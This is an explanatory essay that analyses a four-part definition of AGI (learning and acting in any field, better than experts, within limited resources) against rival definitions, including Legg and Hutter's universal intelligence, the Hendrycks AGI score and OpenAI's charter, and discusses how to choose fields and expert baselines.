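# Defining AGI as learning and acting in any field, better than experts and within limited resources

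## What the definition says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the whole range of work people do with their minds, unlike a program for one job such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Several of the largest technology companies have made it their stated goal. But researchers have never agreed on what would count as reaching it, and the published definitions differ so much that two people can read the same test results correctly and still disagree about whether the system is an AGI.

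One demanding definition sets four conditions for an AGI: it must learn in any field, act in any field, do better than that field's experts, and do so within limited resources.

1. The system learns and acts. It can pick up work it couldn't do before, and it carries the work through instead of only answering questions about it.
2. It can do this in any field, where a field is a body of related tasks with its own knowledge and its own experts, such as tax law or plumbing.
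3. It does better than the experts in that field.
4. It keeps within limits on time, computation, energy, money, data and tools.

The definition covers acting as well as learning. Answering a question is one step, but most paid work takes many steps, and errors accumulate. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, calculates that a twenty-step job comes out right only about half the time even if each step goes right 97% of the time, yet people do jobs like that all day.

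### The test in symbols

As a test, the four conditions fit on one line:

For every field d in D: S(d, B) ≥ E(d)

D is the list of fields the tester has chosen, and d is any one of them. B is the budget, the limits on time, computation and other resources. S(d, B) is the system's score in field d within that budget. E(d) is the expert baseline, the score that skilled people reached on the same tasks under stated conditions. A task is one piece of work with a goal and a way to score the result. Nobody can test every task in a field, so both scores are averages over a task distribution, which is a list of tasks and their weights.

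The formula requires learning without giving it a symbol, because D must include some fields that the system could not handle when the test began. In those fields, the budget applies to the studying and the work combined.

Suppose the list contains tax law and bookbinding. Experienced accountants get 92 out of 100 returns right, at three hours a return. A system that gets 95 right at the same speed passes in tax law. If it needs three weeks and a data centre for each return, it fails even with 95 right, because the budget was three hours. Now suppose bookbinding is new to the system. It gets the manuals, some leather and whatever practice time the budget allows, and then its books are compared with those of experienced binders. If its books are worse, the system fails the whole test, however good it is at tax, because the definition includes the words "for every field".

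The sentence and the symbols differ slightly, since "better than experts" would strictly be >, and the test uses ≥. This matters little, because any real score has a margin of error wider than the gap between the two. The choice of E(d) matters much more, because a baseline from the average licensed accountant makes a different test from one based on the best accountant in the country.

The nearest published counterpart to this form is *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), which treats AGI as always relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a performance measure and an explicit resource budget. *The Relativity of AGI* also argues against defining AGI as "human-level intelligence". People differ so widely in upbringing, schooling and access to tools that "performs like a human" has no fixed reference point. Human competence is also an adaptation to a fairly narrow range of tasks,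 so matching it would prove nothing about generality. The objection about narrowness has little effect on the four-part test, because generality there comes from the list D and the experts only set the required level of performance. The objection about the reference point does apply, and the only way to meet it is to measure E(d) using named kinds of people with known tools on these particular tasks.

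It is harder to reconcile "any field" with "limited resources". *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) observes that arbitrarily general intelligence is probably impossible under realistic resource constraints, meaning that any real system will fail at some learning tasks. If D included every conceivable field, no system could pass, and the definition would be useless for judging whether a system is AGI. So D has to be a finite list, and "any field" has to mean any field that a fair tester might put on it.

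### What each condition keeps out

We can test whether the definition needs each of its four conditions by looking for a system that meets the other three but plainly isn't what anybody means by AGI.

IBM's chess engine Deep Blue shows why the list of fields has to be long. It beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 under tournament time limits, so it met the expert standard in its one field. But Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that it could not apply that skill to any other problem without a lot of human reprogramming. They make the same point about Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. Moving Watson to insurance or call-centre work would have taken new programming and people to score the relevant data, which they compare to performing brain surgery on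 an employee each time a new kind of task comes up.

One could try to meet the "any field" requirement by bundling narrow programs together. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a team that joins the best narrow programs of the day into one "Kludge AI", which would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. This system would still cover too few fields, but a bigger bundle with a specialist program for everything on the list would meet the requirement. This is a known weakness of definitions that only count abilities. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a very large collection of narrow capabilities can come close to satisfying such definitions while missing what they were meant to capture.

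Only the learning condition excludes a fixed program made of a large bundle of expert routines. Suppose the program covered every field that existed when it shipped and used few resources. If a legislature then passed a new tax code, or a laboratory invented an instrument that needs trained operators, human experts could retrain within months, but the program would not improve. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes learning as the ability to acquire new knowledge, skills or behaviours through experience, study or instruction. The forms it lists include learning from the consequences of one's own actions and learning by watching someone else do the task.

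Crosby and Shevlin (2020) object to definitions of intelligence that rule out systems with little need to learn. They describe a "Resilient Expert", which has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never meets a problem it lacks the means to solve. They think many animals we're inclined to call intelligent may be like this. Their objection seems right about the word "intelligent", but it matters less for AGI, where people want to know what a system will do with work that nobody prepared it for. Still, a tester who only sets problems covered by the system's existing knowledge and methods can't tell a Resilient Expert from a learner.

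A giant lookup table can satisfy every part of the definition except the resource limit. Such a table lists every possible request alongside the answer that a panel of the world's best experts would give. It contains no reasoning. It could even have entries for fields not yet invented, with each stage of a beginner's progress written out in advance. But any resource limit would exclude the table because of its size. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible requests of a hundred words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those requests are gibberish, but keeping only one in every 10¹⁰⁰ still leaves 10³⁰⁰.

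Real systems can fail in the same way by smaller margins. Aguirre estimates that o3, a model OpenAI announced at the end of 2024, used roughly 10²¹ to 10²² arithmetic operations on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract pattern-finding. Competent people take between ten and a hundred seconds on each puzzle. He roughly estimates that matching human text processing for a hundred seconds takes at most 10¹⁸ operations, so o3 used at least a thousand times as much computation, and whether that counts as a pass depends entirely on B.

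The average adult can learn new things, needs few resources, and can attempt nearly any field, but no one can outperform the experts in every field. Aguirre acknowledges that no human meets his version of the standard, which he likens to the intelligence of a large collection of top experts combined. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues more generally that people are not general intelligences, because an AGI's domain is any capability that can be learned efficiently and people can learn only some of these.

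Some readers reject the definition because most humans don't meet it. The LessWrong post *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* makes this objection in its title. An alternative from the same page sets the bar at the median human with a month of training, for every task done on a computer. The objection is strong if the question is whether a machine has the flexible sort of mind that people have, but much weaker if the question is whether it could stand in for all the experts, since no one expects a single person to do that.

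A MIRI post expresses doubt that any one human could pass vocational exams for a long list of important jobs, but suggests that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had an entire lifetime to train for each. On that view, gifted people fall short because they lack the time to train. The expert standard and the resource limit are therefore not fully separate conditions, and a tester who loosens one also loosens the other.

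### Where the parts come from

The four-part definition appears to be a composite with no single author. Most of its parts are older than current AI systems.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races in which Gubrud (1997) examined what would happen to the military balance once factories and armies could run without people. By advanced AGI he meant systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. His examples include running a mine, flying an airplane and planning a battle. The criterion is whether a system can replace a human mind in such work, so it need not resemble a brain or be conscious, unless the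 job somehow requires consciousness.

Gubrud's definition already includes learning and breadth, although the breadth is limited to industry and war. It compares AI with the human brain rather than with the best people in each line of work. Gubrud expected computers to overtake brains on a per-cost basis within a few decades, but he did not make cost part of his definition.

The term spread a little later. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces its popularity to researchers who felt that their field had narrowed around projects like Deep Blue in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

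In a 2005 article, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than automating human work with one special-purpose program after another. Such a system would start with a minimal but still extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve by learning. He also proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces a sample of job titles from his article, including paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counselor. The test therefore includes manual work and requires only acceptable performance, a much lower standard than beating experts.

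Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too hard, and his reply was that humans do all of those things. But no one person does them all. "Human-level" AI can be defined by the abilities of one person or of people collectively, and the four-part definition clearly uses the collective standard.

The roadmap by Adams and colleagues, which adapts an earlier list by John Laird and Robert Wray, makes the resource limit an explicit requirement. It includes limited computational resources, along with novel and diverse tasks, among the characteristics of AGI agents and their surroundings. Its first requirement for the agent's design is that new tasks do not require reprogramming. Laird and Wray called for a fixed structure for all tasks, whereas the roadmap allows a system to alter its own structure drastically, so long as the system makes the changes and a programmer doesn't.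 This condition is a good way to distinguish learning from maintenance. The roadmap's goal, however, is still human-level performance.

The closest published match to the whole definition is what Aguirre calls "full" AGI. He rejects "human level" as a threshold because people vary too much and a machine will be far above them in some abilities while below them in others. He instead classifies AI by capability. Narrow AI handles one task or family of tasks. General-purpose AI adapts to various tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, and comes in grades. A human-competitive system works at about the average human level. An expert-competitive one does most tasks at expert level, with significant but limited autonomy. Full AGI does roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, "at or beyond expert level, with efficient learning and knowledge transfer". Superintelligence outperforms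 collective human expertise. Separately, he describes "Tool AI", capable assistants under guaranteed human control, which he would like companies to build.

In March 2025 he counted OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as human-competitive. He thought o3, with the right tools and software around it, was possibly expert-competitive in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. He had no examples of full AGI. He treats the grades as points on a continuum, which is sensible but provides no cutoff for anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer.

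Unlike the composite definition, full AGI covers only intellectual tasks, so it excludes plumbing. It also uses the word "efficient" instead of setting a resource limit. Aguirre's standard for expertise varies between "top human expert level" in his main text and "expert level" in his table, and whether a system qualifies would often depend on which one is used.

*My Current Definition of AGI*, a blog post by Miessler (2023), gives a close match. It defines an AGI as a system that can apply information to new situations, in any intelligence-based task, at least as well as an average human professional in the field. This definition covers three of the conditions, with a lower bar for performance, but doesn't limit the resources the system may use.

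### The rival definitions side by side

Definitions of AGI that compare the system with people mostly don't limit its resources, and vice versa.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) collects many definitions of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest) both use a human comparison. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind use graded levels, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and put "expert" at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.

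Other definitions give more weight to resources or efficiency. MIRI quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on achieving complex goals with limited computation, and itself uses Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization". *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) reports that Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) extends the idea to open environments. François Chollet's definition is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By contrast, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence", a mathematical measure of success across all computable environments, sets no human standard or resource limit. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists resource constraints among the questions it does not address.

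According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a working definition would have to combine the existing families of definitions, and the field has not done so. The four-part definition is an attempt to combine them. In the table, a dash means that the wording does not cover the point.

| Definition | Learns and acts | In any field | Better than experts | Within limited resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
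| The four-part definition | takes up new fields and does the work | every field on the list | at or above the expert baseline | a stated budget |
| Gubrud | acquires and uses general knowledge | any phase of industrial or military work | rivals or surpasses the human brain | brain-like speed, no budget |
| Nilsson | people can teach it any job | the jobs people do for pay | acceptable work | – |
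| Legg and Hutter | success in unfamiliar environments | all computable environments | a sliding score, no human bar | – |
| Goertzel | generalises across goals and contexts | complex goals and environments | – | limited computation |
| Yudkowsky | optimises across domains | many domains | – | efficiency, no figure |
| Wang | adapts | – | – | limited resources |
| Xu | adapts or learns | open environments | – | limited resources |
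| Bostrom (superintelligence) | – | virtually all domains of interest | far above humans | – |
| OpenAI's charter | highly autonomous | most economically valuable work | outperforms humans | – |
| Chollet | acquires new skills | problems outside its design and training | – | efficiency, no figure |
| Morris and colleagues | learning new skills is one of the tasks | a wide range of non-physical tasks | graded, "expert" at the 90th percentile | – |
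| Miessler | applies information to new situations | any intelligence-based task | average professional or better | – |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | storing new information is one of the abilities | the breadth of human cognition | well-educated adult | – |
| Aguirre (full AGI) | autonomous, learns and transfers skills | roughly all intellectual tasks | at or beyond expert level | "efficient" learning, no figure |

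## Choosing the fields

The test requires choosing D, the list of fields, first, and a system that passes on one list may fail on another. Researchers have three main ways of making the list. They can include every environment a computer could simulate, the mental abilities psychologists measure in people, or the work people do for pay.

### Every computable environment

The widest list of fields comes from *Universal Intelligence* by Legg and Hutter (2007). They wanted a measure that would work for dogs and robots as well as people, and they condensed dozens of published definitions into one, which defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this approach among the closest researchers have come to a consensus.

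An environment here works like a game in which the agent makes a move and gets back an observation and a reward. Rewards replace instructions because many agents can't understand them. Animal trainers use treats for the same reason. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

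The measure adds up the agent's success over all such games:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, including ones with chance in them, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
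- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A program has to run on some particular computer, and Legg and Hutter call that computer the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it, so simple environments count most.

Some weighting is unavoidable because E is infinite, and the items in an infinite list can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on any intelligence test.

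Two small games, adapted from their paper, show how the sum works. In the alternation game, the agent presses "up" or "down" and gets a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. In the slide game, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and get a larger one on the next turn as it slides down. Rewards in both games halve with every turn, and the reward for resting is a sixteenth of the reward for sliding on the same turn.

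Suppose agent A remembers its last move but never plans beyond the next reward. In the alternation game it alternates perfectly and collects 1/2 in total, but in the slide game it always rests at the bottom and collects only 1/16. Agent B plans two turns ahead but doesn't remember its last move. It climbs the slide whenever it can and collects 1/3, but in the alternation game it presses the same button forever and gets nothing. If the shortest program for the alternation game takes 5 bits and the shortest for the slide game takes 7 (real programs would be longer), the weights are 1/32 and 1/128, and A's score is 1/32 × 1/2 + 1/128 × 1/16, or about 0.016. On a different reference machine, the slide game might have the 5-bit program instead.

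| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the alternation game | 1/2 | 0 |
| Reward in the slide game | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Score if alternation takes 5 bits and the slide 7 | 0.0161 | 0.0026 |
| Score if alternation takes 7 bits and the slide 5 | 0.0059 | 0.0104 |

A is about six times as intelligent as B on the first machine but less intelligent than B on the second, although neither agent plays differently.

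This list is attractive because nobody has to pick the fields. It also rates narrow systems as low as the four-part definition does. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that records which actions have led to reward in which situations. The learner scores higher because Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns in anything other than chess. The measure also includes learning, because the agent isn't told which environment it is in and collects more reward if it works this out sooner.

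Legg and Hutter deliberately set no resource limit, because a rat that could learn and solve problems like a human wouldn't count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They would also accept the giant lookup table if it performed well. So a tester who used their list would still have to add the fourth condition, the resource limit.

A bigger problem is that nobody can compute the score. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require running all the shorter programs and checking what each produces. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, which tests can approximate. They compare it to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern, although statisticians can only check for a finite number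 of patterns. To approximate Υ, they suggest generating environments at random, running the agent in each, and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts a program's running time.

The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published in 1998, already did something like this on a small scale. It consists of letter puzzles with a calculated complexity. For example, "a, d, g, j, _" has complexity 9 (the answer is m), and harder puzzles have higher values. People have taken the test, with sensible results. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a new C-test for what it calls "supraintelligence". But Legg and Hutter criticized the original for only having the subject complete sequences, whereas an agent in the real world has to act and deal with the consequences.

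The problem of choosing a reference machine is harder to avoid. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect can be. Their example was AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and gets the highest possible score when it and the measure share a reference machine. They built a measure that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward forever. On that measure, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that opens with a different move scores at least 0.999.

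Choosing a different reference machine can also raise the score of any agent that a computer can run as close to the top as one likes, even if the agent does nothing. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

These are worst cases, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. Two sensible people choosing two ordinary machines might well agree about most agents. But nobody has a rule for telling natural machines from unnatural ones. One could require that each machine can run the other's programs with only a short translation program, but Leike and Hutter point out that this rule needs a reference machine of its own to define "short". *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* takes the result as a reason to stop scoring software by itself, because success also depends on the hardware and on the surroundings where somebody judges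 the outcome.

Even with a perfectly natural machine, the weights would be wrong for judging an AGI. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Tax law is one example. If its shortest description took a million bits (125 kilobytes), its weight would be 2^(−1,000,000), and a system could fail at tax law with no visible change in its score. The four-part definition requires the system to pass in every field, so it can't use a sum that gives whole professions almost no weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

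Legg and Hutter themselves no longer apply the measure literally. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote on what might follow AGI, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It uses the universal score only as theoretical support for the idea that intelligence is a continuum. The report suggests that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict restriction would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI, but testers don't need those theorems.

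### The abilities that psychologists measure

One can choose the fields by asking what human minds do, rather than what a computer could simulate. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, does this by taking its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which the paper calls the best-supported model of human intelligence.

The theory grew out of more than a century of factor analysis. Psychologists gave many tests to many people and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. They took each group as a sign of one underlying ability. The resulting hierarchy has general intelligence at the top, a number of broad abilities below it, and below those many narrow ones, such as induction or spatial scanning. Most intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this scheme.

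Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from the broad level and made each worth 10% of an "AGI score", so that no system can score high by excelling at only a few. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
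| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning, guessing what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and updating information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling things fluently and without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
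| Visual processing | interpreting, reasoning about and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

These results are from 2025. The *A Definition of AGI* website lists no scores for later models, so they are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

The zero for memory storage matters most here because that ability comes closest to the learning condition out of the ten. Its tests include whether a system remembers the gist of a story later on, or keeps following a user's correction without a reminder. An employee who scored zero would have to relearn the job every morning. But memory storage counts for only a tenth of the total, so a system could reach 90% without it.

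The list is useful because it is finite, psychologists have spent decades refining the tests, and anyone can check a system by hand. It also shows where a system is weak, which a test of finished work may not. For example, a model that can't remember a client from one week to the next may still produce a good tax return if somebody pastes in the whole file each time.

These tests may not measure the same thing in a machine, though. A psychologist can learn a good deal about a person from a vocabulary test that takes a few minutes, because in people vocabulary goes together with many other abilities. Nobody can assume that this is true of software. Legg and Hutter made this objection in 2007, when other researchers proposed giving machines standard IQ tests. Anyone using such a test assumes that the test-taker isn't just a collection of special routines for answering IQ questions. That assumption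 is safe for a human, or even an ape, but a computer program could be just such a collection and get a respectable IQ while being useless at everything else.

The profile in the table supports the objection. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, and an educated adult with that combination would have a neurological disorder. Abilities that go together in people evidently don't have to in these models, so testers can't assume that a system that does well on one test has the abilities that usually accompany that result. Melanie Mitchell makes a related argument in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) about why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do and how researchers could measure it better.

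The framework in *A Definition of AGI* has two features that make it harder for a collection of special routines to score well. It tests many narrow abilities separately, because a system might get through a broader task by using one strength to make up for a weakness. It also describes types of tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so testers can add new questions, which makes it harder to build a program for the test. But neither feature shows that a high score predicts what a machine can do outside the test, as a high score does for people. Showing that would require comparing the scores of many AI systems with their performance at real work.

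A simpler problem for the four-part definition is that these abilities aren't fields. Working memory isn't a profession, for example, so it has no experts to beat. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that they measure neither specialised professional knowledge nor physical skill. A system could score 100% and know no more about tax law than an educated person who has never practised it. The ten abilities would be good for diagnosing why a system has failed in some field, but they can't replace the list of fields.

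### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition covers much the same fields as Nilsson's employment test but requires better performance.

Paid work suits the four-part definition better than the other two lists. Jobs come with experts, and many also come with exams, prices and records of past work, so a tester can find out what good performance looks like and what it costs. Paid work includes plumbing as well as tax law. Governments already publish long lists of occupations, which nobody wrote to make a particular AI system look good or bad.

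The charter's wording leaves a lot open, however. It sets no limit on resources. It doesn't mention learning, so the large bundle of fixed expert routines would qualify. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best in the world. "Most" depends on how one counts. If a system outperforms people in 60 of 100 occupations, but those 60 account for only 40% of all wages, it outperforms them in most occupations but in less than half of the work by value.

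"Economically valuable" is also an odd boundary. It includes a paid nanny's work, but it is unclear whether it includes the same work done by a parent. It may exclude mathematics that nobody will pay for. The boundary also shifts as machines improve. If they make translation almost free, translators' wages fall and translation becomes a smaller part of economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the criterion itself, arguing that it reduces engineering, scientific and social questions to economic metrics. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, add that nobody could assess whether a system meets it, because the set of tasks keeps growing.

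A tester can repair most of this by dropping "most" and "economically valuable" and freezing the list of fields on a set date. A field belongs on the list if it has human experts, paid or not, and an agreed way to tell good work from bad. The second requirement excludes fields like astrology, which also have experts. The list should include fields that are new to the system, as bookbinding was in the earlier example, but people must already practise them, because otherwise there is no expert baseline.

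### Can a finite system be good at everything?

Some researchers think general intelligence is impossible, whichever fields are on the list. They rely mainly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, any two methods of searching for the best solution do equally well on average across all possible problems.

A small example shows why this kind of result holds for prediction. Of the sixteen sequences of four binary digits, two begin with 0, 0, 0. One ends in 0 and the other in 1. If all sixteen sequences are equally likely, predicting that the pattern will continue is right half the time, and so is predicting that it will break. The same is true after any other three digits, so no method of prediction does better than a coin toss.

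The argument depends on every sequence being equally likely. A world like that would have no patterns, so there would be nothing in it to learn. Legg and Hutter gave this answer in 2007. Their measure gives more weight to simple environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. *Human ≠ AGI* quotes François Chollet making the same point about the real world, that the tasks that matter in our universe are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible problems. For example, doctors can learn from past patients because future patients will resemble them.

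In *Human ≠ AGI*, Roman Yampolskiy proposes another way around the theorem, which is to give an AI many algorithms and have it choose the right one for each problem. Strictly speaking, the theorem would still apply, because a program that chooses between algorithms is itself an algorithm, and over all possible problems its choices would be no better than chance. The idea works well enough in practice, but only because real problems have features that show what sort of problem they are.

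Goldfeder, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and their colleagues have a second argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. A system has finite energy. If it divides that energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share goes to zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. They point to biology, where a generalist species never has the ideal traits for any one habitat, and to markets, where firms that fall below the required standard disappear.

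This is a good argument against an infinite list of unrelated tasks, but it is much weaker against a finite list, where each field's share may be small but isn't zero. It also ignores how much fields have in common. Someone who has learned statistics for epidemiology doesn't need to learn it again for insurance. And the four-part definition doesn't require a system to beat every specialised machine. A general system might lose to a dedicated chess program and still pass in chess, because it only has to beat human players.

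To support his claim that people aren't general either, Yampolskiy lists things that machines have learned to do and that he thinks people could not. His examples include working out a password from the sound of typing, estimating someone's face from their voice, and telling from a picture of the retina whether a person smokes. He also quotes a thought experiment by LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts the roughly one million nerve fibres that run from each of an infant's eyes to the brain and reconnects them in a fixed random order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see normally, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

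Some of the examples are stronger than others. Perhaps nobody can read smoking habits from a retina only because nobody has spent ten years practising. Yampolskiy suggests proving that a task is beyond people by estimating how fast a person could process the necessary data and showing that even a life of 120 years would be too short, but he doesn't do this calculation for any of his examples. Still, he is surely right that such tasks exist. Chollet, whom he also quotes, mentions that people can't really handle four-dimensional space, and that they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest.

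The dispute became public in December 2025. LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that even humans aren't really generalists (Sullivan, 2025, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of thing it is learning. But he called brains "extremely general", because in theory a system built like a brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He thinks the same is true of today's large AI models. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

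Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues replied a few months later. They deny that they have confused the two ideas, and say that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is roughly a universal computer, and argue that even if it is, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel general, they write, because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever but is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. They would replace AGI with a goal they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which emphasises how fast a system learns.

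Much of this exchange is about whether to count what a mind could learn with unlimited time or what it can learn in the time it has. The four-part definition is consistent with LeCun's view on this because it includes a budget, so a system that would need a million years to master bookbinding fails. To show that the definition is impossible to meet, LeCun would also need to show that no finite system can cover the fields on the list.

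If the list contains only fields with human experts, he can't show that, because a finite system already covers all of them at expert level. It consists of the experts and some way of sending each job to the right person. Each expert learned the field within a human lifetime, using a brain that weighs about a kilogram and a half, so each field can be learned with modest resources. Whether one machine can match the experts in every field, and with what resources, is an engineering question that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't settle.

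The restriction leaves out useful work that no person can do, as in the retina example, so a system gets no credit for it. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this a serious fault, and think it inconsistent to call a system "general" when people have drawn up the list to fit themselves. Their complaint about the word is fair. Anyone who wants to know whether a machine could take over the work of human experts can accept an inaccurate name, but should report abilities outside the list separately, because some may matter more than anything on it.

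### Whose list it is

All three lists depend on somebody's judgement about what matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. They say intelligence is like health or well-being, because calling something intelligent implies a view about which abilities are desirable. They use the name "Presuming Value-Neutrality" for the trap of presenting a definition of AGI as purely technical, which hides a political or ethical choice.

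The charter's list clearly reflects a choice, since it openly ranks work by its economic value. The ten abilities also reflect choices, though less obviously, such as giving reading the same weight as hearing and leaving out physical skill. More surprisingly, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use universal intelligence as an example of the trap, although Legg and Hutter describe their measure as objective and free of any subjective criteria. Leike and Hutter's work supports the criticism, because they proved that the choice of reference machine can put almost any agent at the top.

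Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that researchers should give up AGI as the field's overall goal, pursue several specific goals instead, and involve more kinds of people in choosing them. A tester can accept their argument about values without giving up AGI as the overall goal. People use their values to decide whether childcare goes on the list of fields. Once it is there, whether a system looks after children better than experienced carers do is a question of fact, and people who disagree about the list can still agree on the answer.

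A tester should publish the list of fields, the reasons for it and the names of the people who chose it before the test begins, because afterwards it is too easy to find reasons for dropping the fields in which a favoured system did badly. Rechecking the verdict with other lists that reasonable people have proposed also helps, because anyone who relies on the verdict needs to know if a system passes only when nursing, for example, is left out.

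## Setting the expert bar

After listing the fields, the tester needs an expert baseline, E(d), for each one. The same group of experts can supply several different baselines, so "better than experts" does not specify one standard.

In the tax example, experienced accountants got 92 returns out of 100 right and the system got 95. Suppose 92 is the average for ten accountants who scored 84, 87, 89, 91, 92, 93, 94, 95, 97 and 98. The system beats the average and seven of the ten accountants. But two accountants did better, so the system fails if "experts" means the best accountant in the group.

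A team would raise the bar again. If three average accountants prepare every return separately and use the answer that at least two of them reach, they get about 98 right, assuming their mistakes are independent. Real mistakes aren't independent, because a hard return is hard for everyone, so an actual team would gain less. The team also spends nine hours on each return instead of three. A tester who uses a team as the baseline should give the system the team's budget too.

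### The Levels of AGI scale

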